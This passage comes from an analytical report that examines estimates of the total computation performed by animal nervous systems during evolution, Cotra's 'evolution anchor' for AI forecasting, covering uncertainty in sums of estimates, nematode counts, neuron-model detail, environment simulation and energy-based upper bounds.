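total FLOP = seconds × (animals in group 1 × FLOP/s each + animals in group 2 × FLOP/s each + …)

Cotra's comparison of nematodes and humans is a small version of this sum. The nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP/s and today's 7 billion humans about 7 × 10^24, for a total of 1.7 × 10^25. The average per animal is 1.7 × 10^4 FLOP/s. Humans are one in about 140 billion of these animals but raise the average by 70% (own calculation). The figure used for an average animal therefore has to be the arithmetic mean, which can be far from the figure for a typical animal.

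The comparison applies only to the present. If 7 billion people had lived throughout the last thousand years, their brains would have performed about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, or two-millionths of 10^41 (own calculation). Cotra likewise notes that humans are far more numerous now than for most of evolutionary history. A full calculation would have to sum over periods as well as groups.

The order of magnitude of a sum depends mostly on its largest term. Adding a group that performs a tenth as much computation as the nematodes raises the total by 0.04 orders of magnitude, and adding one that performs a hundredth as much raises it by 0.004. Ten groups as large as the nematodes would together perform only one order of magnitude more computation than the nematodes alone. Cotra's sum leaves out other animals with few neurons, but the omission matters only if some of them perform at least about as much computation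 as the nematodes.

Which term in the sum is largest can depend on the estimates. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range, today's humans would add less than 1% to the nematodes' computation. At 10^17, the top of the range, they would perform 70 times as much as the nematodes if the nematodes' rate stayed the same (own calculation). But someone who chooses 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain probably does so because they think each synapse needs more computation than Cotra assumed, and a worm's synapses would then need more too.

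### Independent and shared errors

Suppose the best guess for each of two groups is 10^25 FLOP/s. As in the worked example, the intervals are 2 orders of magnitude wide for each population and 4 for each rate, so the interval for each group's computation is about 4.5 orders wide. The table shows how the combined result depends on which errors the groups share (own calculation).

| Errors that the groups share | Median (FLOP/s) | 90% interval (FLOP/s) | Width | Chance below 10^24 FLOP/s |
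|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^25 | 10^24.1 to 10^27.7 | 3.6 | 4% |
| FLOP/s per animal | 3 × 10^25 | 10^23.3 to 10^27.6 | 4.3 | 13% |
| FLOP/s per animal and population | 2 × 10^25 | 10^23.1 to 10^27.5 | 4.5 | 17% |

If the errors are independent, the median total for two groups is six times the median for one, though adding the best guesses would only double it. This is because the total is large if either group is large, but small only if both are small. The effect grows with the number of groups. The median of the largest of ten such groups is about 10^27 FLOP/s, so the median total is more than 100 times the best guess for one group, while adding the ten best guesses would give only 10 times that guess.

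This could make 10^41 FLOP look far too low, but the errors in the rate are unlikely to be independent. Most of them come from one question, which is how much of a neuron's biology a computer has to simulate. If each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 1, the estimate is a hundred times too low for worms, insects and humans alike. The FLOP/s per synapse can then be taken outside the sum:

total FLOP = seconds × FLOP/s per synapse × (synapses in group 1 + synapses in group 2 + …)

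An error in a factor outside the brackets affects the whole total, however many groups are inside them. If every group shares all of the error in the rate, the interval for the total can't be narrower than 4 orders of magnitude, even with a perfect census of every species. Independent errors, such as those in separate animal counts, partly average out when no group dominates. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate also multiplies a shared factor by a sum over groups, but it uses neurons in place of synapses.

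The table's middle row is probably closest to the truth. In that row, splitting the animals into two groups narrows the interval only from 4.5 to 4.3 orders of magnitude. The groups may not share all of the error in the rate, since insect neurons could need less computation than human ones for reasons that don't apply to worms. If so, the result would move towards the first row and the median would rise somewhat.

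### The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation

The sum of log-normal quantities has no simple formula for its distribution. The oldest shortcut is to treat the sum as log-normal, though it isn't. *Orthonormal polynomial expansions and lognormal sum densities* (2016) traces this method to Wilkinson in 1934. According to Rook and Kerman, Wilkinson worked at Bell Labs, and the method is now called the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation because Fenton published it in 1960.

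The usual version has three steps:

1. Calculate the mean and variance of each term on the ordinary scale.
2. Add the means, and add the variances. If the terms are correlated, also add twice the covariance of each pair.
3. Find the log-normal distribution that has this mean and variance.

The approximation works well for narrow distributions. If the 90% interval for each of two equal groups is a factor of two either way, the approximation correctly puts the median of the sum at 2.1 times the median of one group (own calculation, as are the other results in this section for the approximation). But Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, warn that it can be rather inaccurate, especially in the tails, when there are few terms or their spread is too large. Both conditions apply to a sum over a few groups of animals.

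For the two groups with independent errors, the approximation gives a median of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP/s instead of 6 × 10^25. The upper end of its 90% interval is nearly right, but the lower end is about six times too low. The approximation also gives a 13% chance that the total is below 10^24 FLOP/s, instead of the correct 4%. *On the Approximation of the Sum of Lognormals by a Log Skew Normal Distribution* (2015) likewise reports that Fenton–Wilkinson fits only part of the distribution of a sum.

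With ten groups, the approximation absurdly puts the median of the total at 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s, less than a third of the median for the largest group alone.

The method fails because it matches the mean and variance, which depend on values that almost never occur when the distributions are this wide. Half of the average square of each term comes from values more than 6.3 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, which have about a 1 in 5 billion chance of occurring. The approximation accurately reproduces the effect of these values, but in doing so it misplaces the middle of the distribution, where the true total probably is.

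Schwartz and Yeh's 1982 method, which Rook and Kerman also describe, matches the mean and variance of the sum's logarithm instead. For the two independent groups, it gives a median of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP/s, close to the correct 6 × 10^25. According to Rook and Kerman, later researchers found this method more accurate for low values and Fenton–Wilkinson more accurate in the upper tail. For estimating evolution's computation, Monte Carlo simulation is easier than either method, and it can use the same random error in the rate for every group.

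### Adding the computation needed for an environment

Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out the environment. A simulation of evolution would have to include it, because what a neuron does depends on the stimuli it receives. He compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which needs the state of the board as well as the model.

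The computation for the environment is added to the computation for neurons, so its importance depends on their relative size. Sempere doesn't know how detailed a simulated world would have to be. His low example is the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end, he considers a whole planet simulated as precisely as weather forecasters now simulate the atmosphere, and mentions a weather supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

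Ahuja and Schmidt calculate total computation for Sempere's examples by imagining that the hardware runs for a billion years. The Minecraft computer gives 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they use an older and slower machine than his, peaking at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and get 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both results correspond to 10^16 seconds, as in Cotra's estimate. A full billion years would make them about three times as high (own calculation).

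These estimates are rough even for the examples they describe. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that programs don't use all of a machine's capacity and that a simulation can run faster than real time. The atmospheric model took 1,518 seconds to simulate a day, using about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the Minecraft figure (own calculation). But the model covers only the atmosphere, so Ahuja and Schmidt treat 4 × 10^29 as a minimum for the whole Earth.

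None of this noticeably affects the total, because 4 × 10^29 is less than a hundred-billionth of 10^41. Even Sempere's faster supercomputer would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt therefore leave the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP after adding the environment.

But the computing power needed to run one Minecraft world is a poor guide to how much is needed to simulate the surroundings of 10^21 animals. The table compares the published examples with two that are more demanding, all running for 10^16 seconds (own calculation).

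| Environment | Speed (FLOP/s) | Amount (FLOP) | Total including 10^41 for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft computer | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 10^41 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's atmospheric computer | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 10^41 |
| Sempere's weather supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 10^41 |
| One Minecraft computer for every 5-by-5-metre square of the Earth's surface | 10^25 | 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 |
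| One Minecraft computer for every nematode | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^48 |

Simulating the environment adds substantially to the total once it takes about as much computation as simulating the neurons, or 10^25 FLOP/s. That is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or 10^4 FLOP/s for each nematode. Simulating a separate, detailed environment around every nematode would raise the total by nearly 8 orders of magnitude. The atom-by-atom simulation on Ahuja and Schmidt's list, at 10^60 FLOP, would raise it by 19 orders of magnitude.

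Sempere's post includes a scale from Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with him. Yagudin thinks an environment that adds 10% is within the model's precision. One that needs as much computation as the neurons is concerning, one that needs ten times as much makes the estimate a mistake, and one that needs 10^10 times as much is a disaster. These additions raise the total by 0.04, 0.3, 1.04 and 10 orders of magnitude. Yagudin's scale is strict compared with the worked example's interval, because an environment would need about 170 times as much computation as the neurons to push the total from the median to the upper end.

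Adding the environment's computation, however uncertain, can only raise the total. Suppose the environment needs between 10^28 and 10^48 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and the neurons need exactly 10^41. The median of the total stays at 10^41, because there is a 65% chance that the environment needs less than the neurons do. But there is a 5% chance that the total is above 10^47 FLOP (own calculation). That chance matters to a forecaster who uses the evolution anchor as an upper bound, even if the median doesn't change.

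Sempere recommends changing AI forecasts only slightly, by roughly 0.1% to 10%, unless someone relies heavily on the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to improve his estimate. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up partly because the answer would rest on speculation about what evolution could have needed. They also note that the real environment didn't arise from arithmetic operations. The environment therefore belongs in an estimate of what a developer would need to rerun evolution, not in the total for animal nervous systems.

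## Which input accounts for most of the spread?

Most of the uncertainty about how much computation evolution did comes from FLOP/s per animal, which accounted for 80% of the variance in the worked example. But that share depends on the example's three illustrative ranges. Counts of living animals and estimates for the human brain give a better idea of how wide the ranges should be.

### The time span

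The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 560 million years ago and already had a very simple nervous system, so nervous systems are at least that old. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion years as an overestimate of their age. The two figures differ by only 0.25 orders of magnitude (own calculation), slightly less than the 0.3 in the worked example.

### Counting nematodes

The best count of nematodes comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They compiled microscope counts from 6,759 soil samples and trained a model to predict nematode numbers from 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation. The model's estimate for the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil is (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes.

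That margin spans only 0.13 orders of magnitude, whereas the range Cotra cites, 10^20 to 10^22, spans 2. Replacing her 10^21 with the new count would lower her total from 10^41 to 4.4 × 10^40 FLOP (own calculation).

The true error in the nematode count is larger than the published margin. Van den Hoogen and colleagues warn that extraction can recover fewer than half the worms in a sample, and that their count misses the many nematodes in tropical leaf litter. It also covers only soil, which leaves out nematodes in the sea. If the real number were twice as high, the total would rise by 0.3 orders of magnitude, more than the whole width of the published margin.

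Even a perfect count would cover only the present, but the calculation needs an average over 600 million years. The number of nematodes depends mostly on how much organic matter the soil contains. Tundra samples have a median of 2,329 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil, compared with 81 in hot deserts. Boreal forests and tundra hold about 39% of all soil nematodes, because dead plants decompose slowly in cold, wet ground. In a warmer period with no such regions, the count might have been about 0.2 orders of magnitude lower (own calculation).

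Soils held little organic matter before plants spread on land, roughly 470 million years ago. If soils had no nematodes before then and as many as today ever since, the average over 600 million years would be about 0.1 orders of magnitude below today's count. The medians for tundra and hot desert differ by a factor of 29, or 1.5 orders, so only an extreme change in the world's soils would move the average by more than 1.5 orders (own calculation). Marine nematodes add further uncertainty. A width of 2 orders for the long-run population therefore still seems reasonable, although the modern count is much more precise.

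### Counting insects and their relatives

Land arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, are much rarer than nematodes. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* puts their number at 10^19, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19. It uses data from about 500 sites and warns that researchers tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when arthropods are abundant.

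Shulman and Bostrom also use 10^19, but for insects alone. In the newer count, more than 95% of the soil animals are mites and springtails, which are tiny and are not insects. That leaves fewer than 5 × 10^17 larger arthropods in the soil, and those above ground add little. If each larger arthropod has the fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, and each mite or springtail has 3,000 (a guess based on the smaller insects), they have about 8 × 10^22 neurons in total. That is about a thirteenth of the 10^24 that Shulman and Bostrom assign to insects (own calculation).

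Soil nematodes have more neurons in total than land arthropods. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 4.4 × 10^20 similar worms would have 1.3 × 10^23. Adding the land arthropods raises the total by only 0.2 orders of magnitude. Marine animals could add more, since marine arthropods outweigh those on land about tenfold. Shulman and Bostrom's tenfold allowance for copepods and other animals is therefore not obviously too large, though weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons.

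### Why the rate is so uncertain

Nobody has a count like this for FLOP/s per animal. The most careful work is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, which covers the human brain. He estimates that modeling the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance would plausibly take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The usual calculation of this kind counts signals arriving at synapses and assigns some computation to each. Cotra quotes Carlsmith's figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second. One operation per signal at the low end gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and 50 operations per signal at the high end gives 10^17 FLOP/s. On this reconstruction, the number of synapses contributes 1 order of magnitude to the range, the firing rate 1.3 and the operations per signal 1.7 (own calculation).

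Better measurements could narrow the first two. The operations per signal are harder, because they depend on which of the many processes in a neuron affect what the brain does. Carlsmith lists published estimates that make very different assumptions:

- Simple counts of signals give 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second.
- Ray Kurzweil allows 1,000 calculations per signal, to include interactions in a neuron's branches, and gets an upper bound of 10^19.
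- Estimates based on interactions between proteins, or on the microtubules inside cells, reach 10^21.
- The neuroscientist Henry Markram gives about 4 × 10^29 for simulating the brain's molecules in real time.
- Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed level, the random behaviour of single molecules, takes 10^43.

Several of the simple counts agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy notes that they share an approach and differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate, so if the approach is wrong, they are all wrong. Other estimates avoid this problem by starting from what part of the brain does. Hans Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep-learning systems and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s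 is enough to match it. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they need more than 10^21 at less than 10%. If 10^13 to 10^17 were a 90% interval centred on 10^15, the log standard deviation would be 1.2 and the chance of needing more than 10^21 would be about 1 in 2 million. For that chance to be 10%, the log standard deviation would have to be 4.7 (own calculation). Carlsmith's statements are consistent with any log standard deviation between these two values, so the range of 4 orders of magnitude in the worked example may well be too narrow.

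### One nematode at every level of detail

Multiplying the computation per neuron in each model on Shulman and Bostrom's list by the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* gives a figure per worm that can be compared with Cotra's. The table's last column was calculated for this report using Cotra's 10^21 nematodes and 10^16 seconds.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per nematode | Total with Cotra's animals (FLOP) |
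|---|---|---|
| Higher-level, three orders below simple | 3 × 10^2 | 3 × 10^39 |
| Higher-level, two orders below simple | 3 × 10^3 | 3 × 10^40 |
| Simple | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^42 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^45 |
| Multicompartmental, three orders above Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^48 |
| Multicompartmental, four orders above Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^49 |

Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which puts it between the second and third rows. For any given neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 100 times Cotra's. The number of neurons accounts for 1.5 orders of magnitude of that difference and the time span for 0.5. The choice of neuron model changes either total by 10 orders of magnitude.

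Applying a human per-neuron figure to a worm probably overstates the computation it needs, because *C. elegans* has about 25 synapses per neuron, while humans have 1,000 to 10,000. Estimating per synapse avoids this problem. At 0.1 to 2 signals a second and 1 to 50 operations per signal, each synapse needs 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s, so the worm's 7,500 synapses need 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s (own calculation). This range spans only 3 orders of magnitude because it doesn't include the uncertainty about the number of human synapses. Cotra's figure is well inside it. But the estimate depends on a worm's synapses working like human ones and on simple counts of signals being detailed enough.

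The table shows how much the variance shares depend on that last assumption. It uses the worked example's widths for time and population throughout (own calculation).

| Range for FLOP/s per animal | Width of range (orders of magnitude) | Share of variance: rate | Share of variance: population | Width of 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per synapse, from human figures | 3 | 69% | 31% | 3.6 |
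| Worked example | 4 | 80% | 20% | 4.5 |
| All the neuron models | 10.1 | 96% | 4% | 10.3 |

The rate accounts for most of the spread in every row. The last row treats the list of models as a 90% interval, which is hard to defend, but it shows the effect of ruling none of them out.

### Shares in Cotra's distribution

The further adjustment of about 5 orders of magnitude is the main source of uncertainty in Cotra's distribution for the computation a developer would need. Her widths for the biological inputs are in the separate notebook, so the calculation below uses the widths from the worked example.

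The adjustment's share also depends on whether the 5 is a standard deviation or a scale parameter. Cotra calls it a standard deviation, but software for skewed bell curves usually takes a scale parameter, which is larger than the standard deviation when the curve is skewed. With the strongest possible skew, a scale of 5 gives a standard deviation of 3.0. The table shows both readings (own calculation).

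| Input | Share if 5 is the log standard deviation | Share if 5 is the scale of a strongly skewed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Population | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| FLOP/s per nematode | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Further adjustment | 93% | 83% |

These shares exclude her factor for the efficiency of machine-learning architectures compared with brains. If that factor's range of 3 orders of magnitude either side is a 90% interval, it accounts for 11% of the variance on the first reading and 23% on the second. The three biological inputs then account for a total of 6% and 13%, respectively, and AI development accounts for the rest.

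Biology's share is larger for someone who thinks that any of the neuron models could be right. With a range of 10.1 orders of magnitude for FLOP/s per nematode, and again without the architecture factor, it rises to 28% on the first reading and 52% on the second. Cotra seems unlikely to have used such a wide range, since she puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s in her reports and the most detailed models would require far more. If her ranges are about as wide as those in the worked example, most of her spread comes from uncertainty about how well AI developers will do, and a biologist could reduce little of it.

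### A fact or a definition?

Some of the disagreement about evolution's computation would remain even if everyone knew all the facts, because people could still define "computation" differently. Nobody knows exactly how many nematodes are alive today, but knowing the number wouldn't settle whether to include only the work of neurons.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post about Cotra's report, makes a case for counting much more. Natural selection improves DNA, and the activity of a brain matters to it only by affecting whether the animal survives and reproduces. A heart or a digestive system affects that too, as do the surroundings. The post therefore sees no reason to give neurons special treatment and counts atoms instead:

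10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds

At one calculation per atom per second, the post's factors multiply to 10^60 FLOP, although the post gives 10^70. The post also says that one calculation per second is probably far too low, because each atom's behaviour depends continuously on all the atoms around it. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s for the molecules of a single human brain suggests that the rate could be 15 orders of magnitude too low, since one calculation per atom per second gives only 10^28 FLOP/s for a whole person.

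The argument about DNA is a good reason to doubt that neural activity measures the work of natural selection, but a weaker reason to think that a developer, who can skip the chemistry, needs to simulate atoms. The 10^60 FLOP figure and Cotra's 10^41 could both be right because the first is an estimate for rerunning the living world at a very fine scale and the second is an estimate for nervous systems.

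The adjustment of up to six orders of magnitude for the possibility that Earth was lucky also changes which quantity is being estimated. It would raise the computation a developer should expect to need from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP, but the estimate of the computation performed by animals on Earth would remain 10^41 FLOP.

The size of the adjustment depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers. Universes where intelligence evolves easily contain far more observers, so this rule strongly favours easy evolution and a small adjustment. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were drawn only from observers who actually exist. The fact that humans evolved is then little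 evidence of how hard it was, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Other evidence, such as abilities that evolved several times, therefore becomes important. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under rules other than self-indication, the data are still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although they rule out many versions of that hypothesis.

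Whether the right level of detail is a matter of fact or of definition depends on the question. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which nobody can answer without knowing what the bricks are for. If they have to carry the same traffic, the question has an answer, even if it is hard to find. Similarly, how much computation is enough to match a worm's behaviour is a fact about worms and computers, but how much computation the worm "really does" depends on which of its processes we decide to count.

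### Why separate scenarios are clearer

A single distribution covering all these possibilities would be hard to interpret. Suppose someone gives 60% weight to the worked example's estimate for neurons and 40% to the atom-level estimate, with a log standard deviation of 1.36 for each. The median of the mixture is 10^42.7 FLOP. Swapping the weights moves it to 10^58.7 (own calculation). A modest change of opinion about what to count therefore shifts the median by 16 orders of magnitude, without any new evidence about animals.

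With equal weights on neurons and atoms, the choice between them would account for 98% of the mixture's variance. FLOP/s per animal would seem almost irrelevant, which would mislead anyone who has already decided to count only neurons.

Averaging in the luck adjustment has a similar effect. If every value from zero to six orders of magnitude is equally likely, the median rises from 2 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The higher median is a poor estimate of the computation animals did, and it is of little use to a developer who thinks Earth's evolution was either typical or extremely lucky.

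The table instead shows one estimate for each choice, using the worked example's ranges for time and population and treating every animal as a nematode with 302 neurons (own calculation).

| What the total includes | Median (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons simulated in groups, at 1 FLOP/s each | 7 × 10^39 | 10^38.8 to 10^40.8 |
| Simple neurons | 7 × 10^42 | 10^41.8 to 10^43.8 |
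| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 8 × 10^45 | 10^44.9 to 10^46.9 |
| Most detailed multicompartmental neurons | 8 × 10^49 | 10^48.9 to 10^50.9 |
| Every atom, at one calculation a second | 10^60 | None published |

Each interval for neurons is only 2 orders of magnitude wide, and the intervals don't overlap. Readers can pick the row that matches their question. Two people who quote 10^42 and 10^46 may agree about how many animals there were.

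A forecast of AI needs a single probability, so someone has to weight the relevant scenarios. Cotra states her weights for six hypotheses, so a reader who disagrees with the 10% for the evolution anchor can change it. The level of detail could be weighted in the same way. Weights are appropriate when the uncertainty is about which model is enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour, because one answer is correct and evidence could reveal it. They make less sense for a choice between definitions, where neither option is more likely to be true.

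### Which measurement would help most?

The most useful measurement would be the least computation that reproduces a nematode's behaviour. Researchers could simulate *C. elegans* with progressively simpler neurons until the simulation no longer behaved like the real worm. If this narrowed the estimate of FLOP/s per animal to an interval 1 order of magnitude wide, the worked example's interval for the total would shrink from 4.5 orders to 2.3. If the example had started with the full range of neuron models, the interval would shrink from 10.3 orders to 2.3 (own calculation).

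A partial result would also narrow the estimate. If simple neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each turned out to be enough to match the worm, more detailed models would be unnecessary. The range per worm would then be 300 to 300,000 FLOP/s, leaving an interval of about 3.6 orders of magnitude for the total. A failed simulation would be harder to interpret, since the model might lack detail or have the wrong connection strengths. Carlsmith notes that for brains, too, it is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that anything less would fail.

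The result would also have to apply to other animals. If insect neurons must be simulated in much more detail than a worm's, a perfect simulation of *C. elegans* would settle the rate for nematodes but leave much of the total uncertain.

Another survey of living nematodes would barely narrow the interval for the total, because most of the remaining uncertainty about the population concerns the past. Fossil or chemical evidence about ancient soils and seas could help, but halving the width of the population's range would still leave the total with an interval 4.1 orders of magnitude wide.

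None of these measurements would narrow Cotra's distribution much. If the further adjustment has a log standard deviation of 5, knowing all three biological inputs exactly would narrow the 90% interval only from about 17 orders of magnitude to 16.5, ignoring the skew and the architecture factor (own calculation). Evidence about the adjustment has to come from AI research that compares how much computation trained systems and evolution each needed to reach similar abilities.

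## Can an energy budget narrow the range?

One way to estimate evolution's computation without counting animals is to start from energy. Nervous systems get their energy from food, and nearly all food traces back to sunlight. Estimates of how much sunlight reaches the Earth are far more precise than estimates of how many worms were alive 300 million years ago. Multiplying the energy by the most computation a joule could have powered gives an upper bound on the total. But the computation per joule is about as uncertain as the FLOP/s per animal, so the bound narrows the range much less than it first seems to.

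### The least energy that erases a bit

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (own calculation). Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that computers inevitably use operations whose input can't be recovered from the output. For example, a device that always sets a bit to 0 erases the bit's earlier value and has to give off heat.

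The minimum energy requirement comes from erasing information. Landauer (1991), in *Information is physical*, says that no step in a computer has an unavoidable minimum, although engineers in the 1950s assumed that every logical step did. A machine that never erased information could in principle use less energy than the limit. An energy budget therefore caps the number of erasures, and a cap on FLOP also needs an assumption about how many bits each operation erases.

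The same reasoning works for a single brain, which runs on 15 to 20 watts according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks what's the benefit of a brain*. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Carlsmith asked whether dividing 20 watts by Landauer's limit could cap the FLOP/s needed to match a human brain. The division gives 7 × 10^21 erasures a second (own calculation), almost seven orders of magnitude above the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough.

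### From sunlight to 10^45 FLOP

Ege Erdil applied the limit to the whole planet. His calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, starts from 4 × 10^24 joules a year, about what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy would be enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then makes four reductions to this figure.

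| Reason | Reduction (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 4–5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy doesn't go into evolution | 2–3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K | 2 |
| All four | 10–13 |

He settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. In his post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he calls this estimate big enough to be safe and says Cotra's figure is "not very different", although it is four orders of magnitude lower.

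The largest reductions give 10^43 FLOP over a billion years, and the smallest give 10^46 (own calculation). Treating the three uncertain reductions as independent 90% intervals would narrow this range to between 10^43.6 and 10^45.4, which is reasonable for a best estimate. The safe upper limit is still 10^46, because it shouldn't depend on errors cancelling out.

Erdil's first two reductions together imply that a FLOP uses between 10^6 and 10^8 times the energy of Landauer's limit. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, or 7 × 10^6 times the limit, which is well inside that range. At 10^13 FLOP/s the same brain would use 7 × 10^8 times the limit, and at 10^17 only 7 × 10^4 times, both outside the range (own calculation). Erdil never uses a figure for the brain's FLOP/s, but his reductions are consistent only with an estimate near 10^15.

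The essay *Brain Efficiency* disputes that brains are so wasteful. It argues that a signal travelling along a wire or nerve fibre dissipates the Landauer energy again for every minimal stretch of it, and that brains are mostly wiring. Erdil allows for this possibility in his post. If the essay is right, the second reduction shrinks, but the first should grow by about as much, because each operation then involves many more erasures. The energy per FLOP, which determines the total, stays the same.

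### Sunlight at human efficiency

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical limit with the efficiency of a human. Their brain-energy method divides the power a brain uses by its FLOP/s to get the energy used per FLOP. Their food method does the same with the energy in everything a person eats. They then convert the Earth's energy into FLOP at that rate. They assume that a joule does more computation in a human than the average joule of sunlight does, since much of the light only warms the air or is reflected back into space.

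| Method | Lower bound (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Food energy | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^40 |
| Brain energy | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |

The Landauer row spans 11 orders of magnitude, more than Shulman and Bostrom got from the whole list of neuron models. The other two rows matter more, because Ahuja and Schmidt offer the food method's upper bound as an improvement on Cotra's 10^41. Their recommended 1.79 × 10^40 differs slightly from the 1.67 × 10^40 in their results. It has the same digits as the food method's other two entries, so it may be a copying error.

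Taken literally, 1.7 × 10^40 FLOP would exclude about 80% of the distribution in the three-input example, whose median is 2 × 10^41. The brain-energy bound would exclude about two thirds (own calculation). That would be remarkable for a method whose only animal data come from humans.

The energy calculation described in the paper gives upper bounds more than six orders of magnitude above the printed ones. Over a billion years the Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at a brain's 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Counting the whole body's energy use instead, about 97 watts on a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP (own calculation).

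Some further reduction must account for the gap. In the overview of the spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the formula for each method divides the energy in the system by the energy cost of a FLOP. The overview calls using the Earth's whole energy budget a huge overestimate, but neither it nor the report lists a factor to correct for this.

The digits of the results are a clue to its size. About 1.734 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Over 10^16 seconds, and assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that much power gives 8.67 × 10^46 FLOP by the brain method and 1.79 × 10^46 by the food method. The printed best guesses are 8.67 × 10^37 and 1.79 × 10^37, each exactly a billion times lower (own calculation, as is the rest of this reconstruction).

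The upper bounds seem to use a different estimate of the brain's computing rate than the best guesses do. Ahuja and Schmidt quote 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s as the highest estimate in Carlsmith's report. At that rate, the brain method gives 6.07 × 10^53 FLOP, and the food method gives 1.67 × 10^53 if a person eats 1,500 kilocalories a day. The printed bounds have the same digits but are lower by a factor of 10^13. If they start from that rate, they include a reduction 10,000 times larger than the billionfold one in the best guesses, though an upper bound should use the smaller reduction. But a rate of 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the billionfold reduction would give the same bounds, so the matching digits don't show which rate the bounds use.

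Even the billionfold reduction is much too large. A billionth of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 170 megawatts, enough to feed 1.8 million people. The food method's best guess would require all the animals on Earth to have eaten, on average, no more food than the people of one large city eat. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. They also warn in it that the conversion from energy to FLOP might be fundamentally flawed. Their upper bounds shouldn't replace Cotra's estimate or cut off any part of the distribution.

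### Counting only what plants capture

Animals can use only the energy that plants and other photosynthesising organisms have stored. Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, puts the amount stored at about 3,000 exajoules a year today (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). He assumes it was half as much before plants colonised the land about 390 million years ago, because the sea now accounts for about half of photosynthesis.

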